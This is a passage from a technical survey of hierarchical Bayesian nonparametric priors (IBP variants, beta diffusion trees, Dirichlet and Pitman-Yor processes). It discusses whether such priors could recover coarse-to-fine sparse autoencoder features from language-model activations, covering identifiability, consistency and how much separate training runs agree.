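A second kind of model has a tree over the data points. *The Phylogenetic Indian Buffet Process* (Miller, Griffiths and Jordan, 2008) assumes that this tree is known in advance, like a family tree. Each feature $k$ starts off at the root. Along a branch of length $t$, it switches on with probability $1-(1-\pi_k)^t$, and then stays on for every data point below. The total length from the root to each data point is 1, so each data point has feature $k$ with probability $\pi_k$.

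Related data points therefore tend to have the same features. Suppose $\pi_k=0.1$ and two data points share the first 0.9 of their path. If one has feature $k$, the other has it with probability 0.91. If their paths were separate, this probability would be 0.1.

Miller and colleagues tested the model on simulated choices between nine celebrities, three each from politics, sport and film. Given the tree that generated the data, the model predicted held-out choices better than the IBP did, until there were 1,000 observed choices for every pair. It also needed fewer features. However, its features are still independent of each other, so it has the same reward for absorption as the IBP.

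Finding coarse-to-fine features requires a hierarchy over the features themselves. Three families of models have one, but they relate the features in different ways.

### A tree over directions

Rai and Daumé designed infinite hierarchical factor regression to model gene activity. An IBP determines which genes each hidden factor affects, and a tree determines how similar the effect sizes are between factors. Each gene also has a switch that can exclude it from all factors.

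The prior for the tree is Kingman's coalescent, which comes from population genetics. It starts with all factors separate and merges random pairs until one group is left. Each pair merges at rate 1. With eight factors there are 28 pairs, so on average the first merger takes 1/28 of a time unit and the last takes one unit. Values then drift randomly from the root down to the factors. Two factors that merge early share a long history and have similar effects on the genes.

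Rai and Daumé fit the model using Gibbs sampling with some Metropolis–Hastings steps, which propose a change and accept or reject it at random according to its probability. A greedy algorithm builds the tree by merging factors from the bottom up.

In an artificial data set with 50 genes and 100 samples, the method found the correct number of factors, eight, and recovered almost all of their links to genes. Rai and Daumé also tested it on real data for 226 genes from 251 breast cancer samples, training on 151 samples and predicting two yes-or-no properties of the other 100. The error rate was 14.6% with the tree, 15.8% without it and 17.5% for logistic regression. The tree's advantage is only about one sample in a hundred, which is weak evidence for the hierarchy.

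This kind of tree groups similar directions, but only the leaves are factors, and a child doesn't depend on its parent. The tree could also encourage absorption. If "Lily" and "Sue" have their own orthogonal directions $v$ and $w$, their cosine similarity is 0. After absorption the directions become $u+v$ and $u+w$, with a similarity of 0.5. A prior that expects similar directions within a branch may prefer the second pair. Rai and Daumé left open whether the IBP itself could be hierarchical.

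### Categories that switch on sets of features

Doshi-Velez and Ghahramani (2009), in *Correlated Non-Parametric Latent Feature Models*, add a layer of categories above the features. A data point chooses its categories, and the categories determine its features. They propose three versions:

- In the DP-IBP, each data point has one category, chosen by a Dirichlet process. An IBP determines which features belong to each category. In the restaurant metaphor, the tables serve set meals, and different meals can share dishes.
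- In the IBP-IBP, a data point can have several categories, and it has every feature that belongs to at least one of them.
- In the noisy-or version, the link is uncertain. If $c$ of a data point's categories contain a feature, the feature is present with probability $1-q^c$, for some $q$ between 0 and 1.

A feature can belong to several categories, so the result is a two-layer network rather than a tree. A related model, the cascading Indian buffet process, stacks any number of such layers.

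The DP-IBP greatly reduces the reward for absorption. Suppose "Lily" tokens have their own category, which contains both "female name" and "Lily". Removing "female name" from the category changes a single link, so absorption can raise the prior probability only once for the whole data set. Under a flat IBP, it raises the prior probability again for every "Lily" token. But the DP-IBP gives each data point only one category, so it needs a separate category for each combination of features, just as a mixture needs a separate region for each combination. The IBP-IBP avoids this by allowing several categories per token.

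Doshi-Velez and Ghahramani ran Gibbs sampling three times, for 1,000 steps each, and started the more complex models from the results of the simpler ones. On 700 artificial images of 6 × 6 pixels, the DP-IBP found the four shapes and the nine combinations they occurred in. On images with overlapping combinations, the noisy-or version often learned several copies of the same feature. These copies tend to disappear eventually, but this can take time exponential in the size of the data set.

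They also held out part of five real data sets and compared the predictions. The table includes a flat clustering by a Dirichlet process, which has no shared features. Higher scores are better.

| Data | Size | Flat clustering | IBP | DP-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN development statistics | 155 × 15 | −350,000 | −170,000 | −1,700,000 |
| Joke ratings | 500 × 30 | −45.5 | −58.7 | −44.0 |
| Gene activity | 251 × 226 | −1.2 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
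| Objects seen by a robot | 750 × 23 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Indian households | 398 × 14 | −2.0 billion | −8.0 billion | −2.7 billion |

The DP-IBP beat the IBP on four of the five data sets. It was clearly better than flat clustering only on the joke ratings, so most of its advantage may come from grouping the data points rather than from the features. The UN results are unclear, because the text of the paper says flat clustering did best there. The robot scores must be on a scale other than log probability, because the log probability of a yes-or-no observation can't be positive.

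The more flexible IBP-IBP and noisy-or versions usually did no better than the DP-IBP, even though the robot data, for example, almost certainly contained scenes that belonged to several categories. Doshi-Velez and Ghahramani attributed much of this to the difficulty of fitting these versions.

The features were still informative. In the UN data, Canada and Sweden had only one feature, for high development. The United States had the same feature plus others, which accounted for its relatively high spending on private healthcare and its large prison population. A coarse-to-fine model should describe data this way, with a general feature and additions to it.

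### Beta diffusion trees

The closest match to a tree of overlapping features is the beta diffusion tree, which Heaukulani, Knowles and Ghahramani (2014) introduced in *Beta diffusion trees and hierarchical feature allocations*. Each data point starts as one particle at the root and moves down the tree from time 0 to time 1. On the way, a particle can do two things:

- It can replicate. One copy continues on the original path, and the other takes a new branch.
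- It can stop, in which case it never reaches the end of its path.

The paths that reach time 1 are the leaves of the tree, and each leaf is a feature. A data point has a feature if at least one of its copies reaches that feature's leaf.

Later data points tend to follow earlier ones. If $m$ particles have passed a branching point and $n_r$ of them sent a copy down the branch, the next one does so with probability

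$$\frac{n_r}{\theta_r+m}$$

where $\theta_r$ is a positive parameter. With $\theta_r=1$, ten earlier particles and three copies, this is 3/11. The particle can also start a branch of its own, at a rate of $\lambda_r\theta_r/(\theta_r+m)$ per unit of time, which falls as the path gets busier. Stopping follows the same pattern, with parameters $\theta_s$ and $\lambda_s$. The order of the data points doesn't affect the probability of the finished tree, and a finite data set always has a finite number of features.

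The tree also produces the directions. Each particle drifts randomly, and each leaf is a feature whose direction is the leaf's position at time 1. Features that separate late have similar directions. A data point is the sum of the directions of its features, plus noise, so in the published model a feature is either on or off for a data point and doesn't vary in strength.

Heaukulani and colleagues fitted the model with a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, which explores trees through random changes. A typical step selects part of the tree, removes one data point from it and draws a new path down for that point from the prior. The method then accepts or rejects the new tree based on how well it explains the data. Other steps add or remove branching and stopping points.

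The experiments used three small data sets: the activity of 100 bacterial genes at 24 times, 15 development statistics for 161 countries, and 15 measurements for 400 Indian households. In each data set, 10% of the values were held out, in ten different ways. The beta diffusion tree predicted the missing values better than the IBP, the DP-IBP and the IBP-IBP on all three data sets. Its advantage over the IBP-IBP, the second-best model each time, was statistically significant.

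On the household data, it needed only two features in every test, while the other models used more. This fits the idea that a flat model needs extra features to make up for a missing hierarchy, just as hLDA's flat counterpart has to repeat common words in every topic.

In the country data, one feature covered many highly developed countries, a second covered a smaller set of them, and a third covered a still smaller set. Nobody specified this coarse-to-fine sequence in advance. The nesting was not strict elsewhere, because many less developed countries had a specific feature without the broader one next to it in the tree.

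### Making the child require its parent

A child feature can appear without its parent because a particle can send a copy down the child's branch and then stop before it reaches the parent's leaf. Heaukulani and colleagues point out that setting the stopping rate $\lambda_s$ to zero prevents this. Their example is a shopping basket, where anything in the category "toiletries" must also be in "household goods". They suggested this version for future work and did not test it.

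Without stopping, every data point follows the first path to its leaf, so that path's feature is always present and acts like the fixed offset in an SAE. Every other feature has exactly one parent, the feature at the end of the path from which it branched. "Female word" could branch off the first path, and "Lily" could branch off "female word". A "Lily" token would then always have both features, with the penalty of 3.9 nats from the earlier example. A copy of the token could also follow a separate branch for names, but the tree would not require this because "Lily" can have only one parent.

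The prior on directions works against this. Suppose the paths of a parent and child separate at time $t$. If the drift has variance $\sigma^2$ per unit of time, the penalty for directions $p$ and $c$ is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{\|p\|^2+\|c\|^2-2t\,p\cdot c}{2\sigma^2(1-t^2)}$$

Let $u$ be the parent's direction. The numerator is $2$ if the child's direction is $v$ and $3-2t$ if it is $u+v$. For any $t$ above one half, the prior therefore favors $u+v$, the direction an absorbing latent would have. With switches alone, the data rule out this direction, because a "Lily" token with both features would be represented as $2u+v$.

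Language-model features vary in strength, so a realistic version would also need a slab, which is a prior on the strength of active features. This would make absorption possible again, because the parent could be switched on, as the tree requires, but with a strength close to zero. A standard Gaussian slab even favours this, since its log density is half a nat higher at 0 than at 1. With a slab centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25, the log density would instead be 8 nats lower at 0 than at 1. This resembles the large $\pi$ in hLDA, which keeps a parent topic's share of the words from falling too far. The strict tree therefore needs a slab that keeps an active parent's strength well above zero.

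## Can the data determine the tree?

A model is identifiable if unlimited data would determine its parameters, up to harmless relabelling. Trees always allow some relabelling because siblings can be listed in any order. If the root has three children and each of these has four children, there are $3!\times(4!)^3=82{,}944$ possible orderings, which all group the data identically and make the same predictions. The only practical consequence is that we can't average the direction of "node 2" over posterior samples, because node 2 may be a different group in each sample.

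The ambiguity is harmful when two trees fit the data equally well but differ in what a parent represents or in which features have a parent. More data can't distinguish such trees, so the choice between them depends on the prior. Two small calculations show how this can happen with neural network features.

### A parent that never occurs alone

Suppose a parent feature with direction $p$ always occurs with exactly one of two children, $c_1$ and $c_2$. The parent could be "noun" and the children "singular" and "plural". Apart from noise, every activation with the parent is then $p+c_1$ or $p+c_2$. For any vector $v$, we can make the replacements

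$$p \to p+v, \qquad c_1 \to c_1-v, \qquad c_2 \to c_2-v$$

and both sums stay the same. No amount of data can tell us which $v$ is right.

Now give all three directions the same Gaussian prior centred on zero, and let the true directions be orthonormal. If $q$ is the parent's estimated direction, the MAP estimate minimises

$$\|q\|^2+\|p+c_1-q\|^2+\|p+c_2-q\|^2$$

The minimum is at

$$q=\frac{2p+c_1+c_2}{3}$$

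The squared lengths of the three estimated directions add up to 2, compared with 3 for the true ones, so the prior itself mixes the children into the parent. The estimated parent contains half as much of each child as of $p$, and its cosine similarity to $p$ is 0.82. The estimated first child is $(p+2c_1-c_2)/3$, which has a negative component along its sibling $c_2$. Narrow prefixes also mix children into parents, but because of the reconstruction error.

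With $k$ mutually exclusive children, the same calculation gives a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{k/(k+1)}$ between the estimated and true parent. This is 0.95 for ten children and 0.995 for a hundred. The estimate would therefore be least accurate for a two-way contrast like singular and plural, and almost correct for a parent with many children, like "female name".

Requiring the directions to be orthonormal doesn't solve the problem. Any rotation or reflection that leaves $p+c_1$ and $p+c_2$ in place gives another orthonormal set that fits equally well. One such set has the parent $(p+2c_1+2c_2)/3$, which contains twice as much of each child as of the true parent.

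Activations where the parent occurs alone do remove the ambiguity, because they equal $p$ apart from noise. Suppose there are $n$ of them, the noise has the same variance as the prior, and activations with a child are plentiful. The estimate is then

$$q = p+\frac{c_1+c_2-p}{n+3}$$

Ten such activations reduce each child's share to about 0.08, and a hundred reduce it to about 0.01. These figures assume we know which activations have the parent alone, but a real model would have to infer that too.

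Variation in strength also helps, but only with the parent. Suppose activations with the first child have the form $wp+uc_1$, where the strengths $w$ and $u$ vary independently. These activations spread out over part of the plane through $p$ and $c_1$, and those with the second child spread out over part of the plane through $p$ and $c_2$. The two planes meet only along $p$, which fixes the parent's direction. The child's direction is still ambiguous, because for any number $t$

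$$wp+uc_1=(w-tu)\,p+u\,(c_1+tp)$$

When $t$ is positive, the right-hand side describes partial absorption. Both sides use two latents and reconstruct the activation exactly, so only assumptions about the strengths can rule out absorption here.

### Two descriptions of the same switches

The second ambiguity remains even if we know exactly when each feature is present. Take again the parent that is present on 10% of tokens and its child that is present on 20% of those. The absorbing dictionary recodes them as two unrelated features, "parent without child" on 8% of tokens and "child" on 2%. If $H(r)=-r\log r-(1-r)\log(1-r)$ is the average penalty, in nats, for a switch that is on with probability $r$, the true tree's advantage per token is only

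$$H(0.08)+H(0.02)-H(0.1)-0.1\,H(0.2)\approx0.0017$$

The recoded model treats its features as independent, so it predicts that both will be present on $0.08\times0.02=0.16\%$ of tokens, but they never occur together. This missing overlap is the only evidence for the tree that the switches provide.

The evidence shrinks roughly with the square of the parent's frequency. The table fixes the child at 20% of the parent's tokens and shows how many tokens are needed for a 10-nat advantage, which makes the true tree about 22,000 times more probable.

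| Parent's frequency | Advantage per token, in nats | Tokens needed for 10 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0017 | 6,000 |
| 1% | 0.000016 | 620,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.00000016 | 62 million |

The tree is therefore identifiable in principle, and the 500 million tokens that Bussmann and colleagues used for their largest SAEs would be enough in all three cases. But a fitting algorithm has to infer the switches from noisy activations using a model that is only approximately right, and small errors elsewhere in the model could easily outweigh a few thousandths of a nat.

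Strengths may provide better evidence than switches. Suppose the strengths of the parent and child vary independently around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in every dimension. The recoded model has one latent for both features, so it has to treat any difference between their strengths as noise. It therefore loses about 2.1 nats on each token with the child, or 0.043 nats per token overall, which is 25 times the advantage from the switches. If the two strengths always rise and fall together, this evidence disappears, but it is also less clear that the network has two separate features.

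### How more data can add clusters

A Bayesian method is consistent if its posterior concentrates on the truth as the data grow. Identifiability doesn't guarantee this, and the Chinese restaurant process (CRP) can be inconsistent even in very simple cases.

Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, fitted a Dirichlet process mixture to data from a single normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In this mixture, a CRP assigns the data points to clusters, and each cluster is normal with variance 1. The correct number of clusters is one, but the posterior probability of one cluster goes to 0 as the number of data points grows.

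The reason is mostly a matter of counting. With $\alpha=1$, seating one particular point alone is $n-1$ times less probable than seating all $n$ points together. But any of the $n$ points could be the one that sits alone, so the prior odds that some point does are $n/(n-1)$, which is close to 1 however large the data set is. More generally, the odds of splitting off a group of $k$ points are

$$\binom{n}{k}\frac{(k-1)!\,(n-k-1)!}{(n-1)!}=\frac{n}{k(n-k)}$$

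The odds are about 1/2 for pairs and 1/3 for groups of three. Over all group sizes, they add up to roughly $\log n$, which grows without limit. Miller and Harrison proved that the likelihood does not offset this growth. The splits that separate a single point are enough to keep the limiting probability of one cluster below 74%.

*Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) extends the result to many other kinds of cluster, including Gaussians in several dimensions. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (Alamichel, Bystrova and colleagues, 2022) proves that several finite versions of these priors, which cap the number of clusters, are also inconsistent when the cap exceeds the true number.

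Under suitable conditions, the fitted distribution still converges to the true one despite surplus clusters, and the total weight of those clusters shrinks towards zero. A large cluster is therefore more trustworthy than a tiny one. According to *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022), it is unknown how quickly the posterior becomes wrong about the number of clusters, and the choice of $\alpha$ may matter more for data sets of realistic size.

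There are at least three possible repairs:

- Infer $\alpha$ instead of fixing it.
- Use a finite mixture with a prior on the number of components. This is consistent if the mixture is identifiable and the model has the right kind of component.
- Merge similar clusters and discard tiny ones after fitting. Alamichel and colleagues proved that a procedure of this kind gives a consistent estimate for several priors.

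Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues proved in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* (2022) that the first repair, putting a prior on $\alpha$, works in some cases where a fixed $\alpha$ fails. Their general theorem covers one-dimensional clusters of known shape and limited width, such as uniform distributions, whose centres are far enough apart that the clusters don't overlap. It also requires a prior that makes large values of $\alpha$ very improbable. In their example with one uniform cluster, the proof works for a gamma prior with a rate of at least 38. An exponential prior with that rate has a mean of 0.026, which gives an expected number of clusters below 1.4 for a million data points. The proof may require a higher rate than is necessary, but the theorem doesn't show that every prior on $\alpha$ works.

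The repair works because the inferred $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero, which makes each extra cluster less probable. But $\alpha$ shrinks slowly. If all $n$ points are in one cluster, the probability of that grouping is roughly proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$ for small $\alpha$. With a flat prior near zero, the posterior mean of $\alpha$ is about $1/\log n$, which is still 0.07 for a million points.

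All these consistency theorems are about flat mixtures. The nested Chinese restaurant process could plausibly produce surplus children at every node, but the theorems don't establish this. A fitted tree's large branches are probably more reliable than its exact number of leaves.

For activations, the assumed cluster shape may cause more trouble than the CRP. Alamichel and colleagues cite a proof that even the second repair fails when the clusters have a different shape from the one the model assumes. The estimated number of components then grows without limit, because adding components always improves the approximation to the true shape. If activations form a curved or elongated cloud, a tree of round Gaussian clusters could keep dividing it into finer pieces that improve the fit without corresponding to more specific features.

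### What recovery proofs require

Some methods provably recover the true parameters. *Spectral Methods for Nonparametric Models* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2017) proves this for spectral methods applied to the Indian buffet process (IBP) and the hierarchical Dirichlet process. These methods estimate a model from averages of products of the observed values, without searching over possible settings of the hidden variables.

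For the IBP, the method starts with the covariance matrix of the data. The smallest eigenvalues give the noise level, and the number of larger eigenvalues is the number of features. The method then rescales the data to make the feature directions orthogonal, and finds those directions from products of three or four coordinates. It needs products of four because a feature present in exactly half the data points contributes nothing to the corrected products of three.

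The proof requires features that occur independently and are fewer than the data's dimensions. Language-model features probably violate both conditions, since a child feature depends on its parent and superposition represents more features than there are dimensions. The sample size needed for the guarantee is also enormous, growing polynomially in several quantities, including the reciprocal of the product of the feature probabilities if each is at most one half. For ten features with probability 10%, that reciprocal is $10^{10}$, and for twenty with probability 1%, it is $10^{40}$. The method can need far fewer examples in practice. Tung and colleagues recovered shapes in artificial 6 × 6 images quite accurately from 500 noisy examples.

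For the hierarchical Dirichlet process, the error in the estimated topics provably shrinks as one over the square root of an effective sample size if the topics are linearly independent, meaning that no topic is a weighted sum of the others. The method does not learn the hierarchy, which is a known tree of document groups, such as journals within fields.

The shape of the known tree affects the effective sample size because the method weights every branch equally, however many documents it contains. If the root has one child with 100 documents and another with a single document, the effective sample size for these 101 documents is only $2^2/(1/100+1)\approx4$. The method compares three words from the same document, so it needs several draws that share the same topic proportions. An activation is a single vector, and treating it as a sum of many small contributions does not help, because we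 observe only the sum.

Other theorems do recover an unknown tree. In a latent-tree model, we observe only variables at the leaves and infer the hidden nodes above them. Suppose three observed variables depend on one hidden parent and are otherwise independent, and all of them are Gaussian or all have two values. If their correlations with the parent are $a$, $b$ and $c$, their correlations with each other are $ab$, $ac$ and $bc$. From observed values of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.48, we get

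$$a^2=\frac{0.40\times0.30}{0.48}=0.25$$

so $a=0.5$, $b=0.8$ and $c=0.6$, up to a common sign. Two observed variables would give only the product $ab$. This is why latent-tree theorems typically require every hidden node to have at least three neighbours.

The argument doesn't apply directly to activations, because each coordinate depends on many features at once. One would first have to recover the features and then look for a tree over them. Sibling features that exclude each other, like singular and plural, also violate the independence assumption.

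Sparse dictionaries can be identifiable even with more features than dimensions. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) adapts a theorem for data in which each point is an exact sum of at most $k$ directions. The theorem requires the spark condition, which is that no two different combinations of at most $k$ directions give the same vector. If the data cover enough combinations, any two dictionaries that meet this condition and explain the data exactly must be the same, up to order and scaling.

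The theorem guarantees recovery of a dictionary of $d$ directions from $k\binom{d}{k}^2$ data points. With 16 directions and $k=3$, this is 940,800. With 16,384 directions and $k=40$, it is more than $10^{240}$. Far fewer points may be enough. In Song and colleagues' test with 16 directions in 8 dimensions, 50,000 points were enough for a TopK SAE, which keeps only the $k$ largest latents on each input, to learn directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to the true ones, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE.

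Hierarchical data do not cover enough combinations of features, however many points there are. If the child never occurs without the parent, the equation with $t$ above gives two dictionaries that explain every parent-child activation equally sparsely. Both can satisfy the spark condition, yet they differ by more than order and scaling. The theorem rules out such pairs only for data that also include combinations a strict tree forbids. In Song and colleagues' test, every set of three features was equally likely, so the data had no hierarchy.

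Shi and colleagues review further results for and against recovery of the true features. One group proved that a variant of the SAE recovers the features under a particular model of how activations arise. Another group analysed the SAE loss and found that its optimum matches the true features only when they are extremely sparse. None of these results guarantees that an SAE, or a tree prior, recovers a hierarchy from a language model.

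### Do separate training runs agree?

When the correct answer is unknown, a common check is to train twice with different random seeds, which set the starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. They saw low agreement in several layers of three language models.

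Song and colleagues were more optimistic. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, and paired latents across runs to maximize total cosine similarity. For TopK SAEs, the average similarity was about 0.80, though it depended strongly on how often a latent fires.

| Activations per million tokens | Latents | Average similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
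| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,000 | 33 | 0.96 |

A parent fires at least as often as its child, so the upper levels of a hierarchy may be easier to reproduce than the lower ones. However, few of the general latents recurred when Martin-Linares and Ling repeatedly retrained a Matryoshka SAE, which is some evidence against this. Among the SAEs that Song and colleagues tested, including Matryoshka SAEs, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs had the highest agreement.

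Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs less stable than SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity, while Song and colleagues found the opposite. The two studies used different models, dictionary sizes and measures of agreement. Song and colleagues also chose each design's settings to maximise agreement, so their 0.80 is close to a best case. Dictionary size may explain part of the gap between the two studies' main results, since Shi and colleagues describe a pair of SAEs with only 3,072 latents in which 94% of the latents had a counterpart with a similarity of at least 0.7.

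Different runs can find the same wrong features. In the noun example, every run that finds the MAP estimate gives the same wrong parent, $(2p+c_1+c_2)/3$. A loss that rewards absorption can likewise lead all runs to the same absorbed latents. Runs can also differ from each other even when their latents closely match the true features. When Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data with 80 features, the best-matching latents had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features, but the similarity between runs was only 0.77. With spare latents, different runs can represent the same feature in different ways.

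Runs may also find the same subspace but different individual directions within it. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated the chance that each latent reappears in another run. The stable latents contributed most to reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable ones mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text, but together they occupied low-dimensional subspaces that were similar across runs. Similarly, in the noun example, the data determine the plane through $p+c_1$ and $p+c_2$ but not the directions of the parent and children. A tree prior could make runs agree on directions within such a subspace, but the choice of directions would come from the prior rather than the data.

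There is much less evidence about whether separate runs of a tree sampler agree. Keeping only the best of several hLDA runs doesn't show how different the discarded trees were.

A better test would compare groupings instead of node labels. For each pair of data points and each level of the tree, one could compute the fraction of a run's samples in which the pair shares a node, then compare these fractions between runs. Relabelling siblings would not change the fractions. If two tokens share a second-level node in 95% of the samples from one run and 5% of those from another, at least one run has not explored the posterior properly.

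The runs would need independent starting points. Shi and colleagues describe a type of SAE that seemed very stable across runs because every run started from the same dictionary. Its stability advantage disappeared when the starting points were independent. The nested hierarchical Dirichlet process, which Paisley and colleagues initialized by clustering the data, could have the same problem. If every run starts from the same clusters, the final trees may agree only because of that shared start.

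## Are these priors less arbitrary than a prefix distribution?

A tree prior also has numbers set by hand, often more of them than a list of prefix lengths has. But we can use the data to help choose them, whereas we can't learn a prefix distribution from the reconstruction loss it defines.

### Learning the settings

Let $q_m$ be the probability of prefix length $m$ and $C_m$ the average error of that prefix, so the average loss is $\sum_m q_m C_m$. Suppose prefixes of 10, 100 and 1,000 latents have errors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and the longest is the full dictionary. With equal probabilities, the average loss is 0.4. If training could also adjust the probabilities, it would put all the probability on the full dictionary and reduce the loss to 0.3.

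Even after retraining, the lowest error a full dictionary can reach is never above that of a short prefix, because a full dictionary whose later latents never fire gives the same reconstructions as the prefix. Learning the prefix distribution this way would turn the Matryoshka SAE back into a standard one. The weight $\lambda$ of an L1 penalty has the same problem, because the loss is lowest at $\lambda=0$.

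A prior's settings can be learned because its probabilities have to sum to one. The usual criterion is the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over everything the prior allows. For a setting $\alpha$ and unknowns $h$, it is

$$P(x\mid\alpha)=\sum_h P(x\mid h)\,P(h\mid\alpha)$$

The marginal likelihood is the denominator of Bayes' rule, treated as a function of the prior's settings. A prior that spreads its probability over many kinds of data set can give only a little to each, so making it more flexible than it needs to be to fit the data lowers the marginal likelihood.

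The Chinese restaurant process (CRP) shows this on a small scale. Suppose ten data points form groups of 5, 3 and 2. The table gives the probability of that grouping for three values of the concentration parameter.

| $\alpha$ | Expected number of groups | Probability of the observed grouping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 1 in 996,000 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 1 in 75,600 |
| 10 | 7.2 | 1 in 7.0 million |

With $\alpha=0.1$, the prior puts most of its probability on a single group, and with $\alpha=10$, it spreads the probability over groupings mostly finer than the observed one. The best value is about 1.05. In practice the grouping is unknown, so the marginal likelihood averages over all possible groupings.

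We need to average over the unknowns instead of using their best values. An exponential prior with rate $\beta$ gives a strength $z$ the density $\beta e^{-\beta z}$. If we chose the strengths and the rate together to maximise the posterior density, we could set every strength to zero, leaving a model that represents nothing, and make the density as high as we like by raising $\beta$.

Blei and colleagues put a prior on each setting of hierarchical latent Dirichlet allocation (hLDA) and sampled the settings along with the tree. These priors have their own settings, but those affect the result less than fixing the original settings would.

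Shortcuts that make a prior cheaper to fit can remove this advantage. Liang, Zaheer and colleagues (2020), in *Anchor & Transform*, put an Indian buffet process (IBP) prior on word vectors, making each vector a weighted sum of a few shared "anchor" vectors. To avoid sampling, they let the noise shrink to zero while adjusting the IBP's settings to match, which gives the loss

$$\text{prediction error}+\lambda_2\,\|T\|_0+(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)K$$

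Here $K$ is the number of anchors and $\|T\|_0$ is the number of nonzero weights. The algorithm learns $K$ by starting with ten anchors and adding or removing them during training. But the user has to choose $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, because minimizing the loss over them would set both to zero.

### What the user still chooses

In their large experiments with the nested hierarchical Dirichlet process (nHDP), Paisley and colleagues set eight numbers, compared with five prefix lengths in the largest Matryoshka experiment. Two were concentration parameters, two were parameters for the stopping probability and one was for the topics. The other three limited the tree to 20 nodes at the first level, 10 children for each first-level node and 5 for each second-level node, or 1,220 nodes in total. A version of the nHDP for activations would also need a noise model and priors on the directions and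 strengths of features.

Blei and colleagues acknowledge that the settings affect the size, shape and character of the tree. For example, a large $\alpha$ and a small $\eta$ tend to produce more topics. Learning the settings may be one reason the tree for the computer science abstracts grew from 25 topics to about 140, though the researchers also removed the limit on its depth.

They also say the right choice of settings depends on the purpose. They learn the settings when they want to predict new documents, but for exploring a collection they suggest trying several until the tree is useful, much as researchers choose prefix lengths.

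This distinction matters for coarse-to-fine features because the marginal likelihood measures how well a model predicts activations, and the settings that predict best may not give the clearest hierarchy. Blei and colleagues say that a large $\pi$, which keeps the shares of general and specific words similar across documents, leads to more interpretable trees. But learning $\pi$ could make it smaller. Matryoshka SAEs have a similar tradeoff, since using three prefixes instead of five preserved Gemma's predictions better but increased absorption.

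### How sensitive are the results?

An arbitrarily chosen setting isn't much of a problem if it barely affects the result. Paisley and colleagues fitted the nHDP to 2.7 million Wikipedia pages using different settings, and found that the prior on topics and the concentration parameter of the global tree had little effect. They note that the topic prior usually matters in topic models, but here the amount of data outweighed it.

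The settings for individual documents mattered more, because each document's probabilities are estimated from that document alone. But changing them altered the tree only slightly, and the model predicted held-out words about equally well. The researchers tried only values within a range they considered reasonable beforehand, and they did not vary the 1,220-node limit.

Activations would probably show the same pattern. With hundreds of millions of tokens, the prior on a common feature's direction should hardly matter. The prior on which features a token has, and how strongly, would matter more, because each token supplies only one vector. This is also the prior that protects a parent feature from absorption.

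### How many features should there be?

A prior also determines how the number of features grows with the data. In the one-parameter IBP, the expected number of features is $\alpha H_N$, where $H_N\approx\ln N+0.577$. With 40 features per token and 500 million tokens, this is

$$40\times(\ln(5\times10^8)+0.577)\approx 824$$

A typical SAE trained on that many tokens has 65,536 latents. Doubling the number of tokens raises the expected number of features by only about 28, and an expected total of 65,536 would require about 3,200 features per token.

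The number of features can still far exceed the prior mean, though. Under this prior, it has a Poisson distribution with mean 824, so the penalty for having 65,536 features is about 222,000 nats, or only 0.0004 nats per token. A few thousand useful features could easily improve the likelihood by more than that. But if the data can override the growth rule with so little evidence per token, the rule does little to prevent spurious features, much as a CRP can fail to prevent surplus clusters.

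Learning $\alpha$ doesn't correct the mismatch. The probability of an allocation with $K$ features depends on $\alpha$ only through $\alpha^K e^{-\alpha H_N}$, which is highest at $\alpha=K/H_N$. With 65,536 features, the learned $\alpha$ would be about 3,200, even if every token had exactly 40 features. Maximizing the marginal likelihood gives the best setting within a family of priors, but even that setting can describe the data poorly.

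### Priors with power-law growth

Other priors make the number of groups or features grow as a power of $N$. For groupings, the standard choice is the Pitman-Yor process, which adds a discount $a$ between 0 and 1 to the CRP. If $K$ tables are occupied, customer $n$ chooses as follows:

$$P(\text{table }k)=\frac{m_k-a}{n-1+\alpha},\qquad P(\text{new table})=\frac{\alpha+aK}{n-1+\alpha}$$

The discount parameter $a$ moves some probability from each occupied table to new ones. With tables of 5, 3 and 2 data points and $\alpha=1$, increasing $a$ from 0 to 0.5 raises the chance that the next point starts a new table from 1/11 to 2.5/11. For a million data points, the same change raises the expected number of tables from 14 to about 2,250.

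The three-parameter IBP does the same for features, as Heaukulani and Roy (2015) explain in *Gibbs-type Indian buffet processes*. *Economic Complexity Unfolded* (2017) gives its buffet rule. After $c$ customers, the next one takes dish $k$ with probability $(m_k-a)/(c+\theta)$, where $\theta$ is a concentration parameter, and then adds new dishes at a rate that falls more slowly than in the original IBP. With $\theta=1$, the expected number of features is approximately

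$$\frac{\alpha}{a}\left(\frac{N^a}{\Gamma(1+a)}-1\right)$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. For 40 features per token and 500 million tokens, $a=0.3$ gives about 60,000 features, close to the size of the SAE.

Broderick, Jordan and Pitman (2011), in *Beta processes, stick-breaking, and power laws*, distinguish this growth law from a second law for how common the features are. The number of features that occur on exactly $j$ data points falls roughly as $j^{-1-a}$. Equivalently, if we rank features from most to least common, the frequency of a rare feature falls roughly as its rank to the power $-1/a$. We can compare this second law with how often SAE latents fire.

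### Do SAE latents follow these laws?

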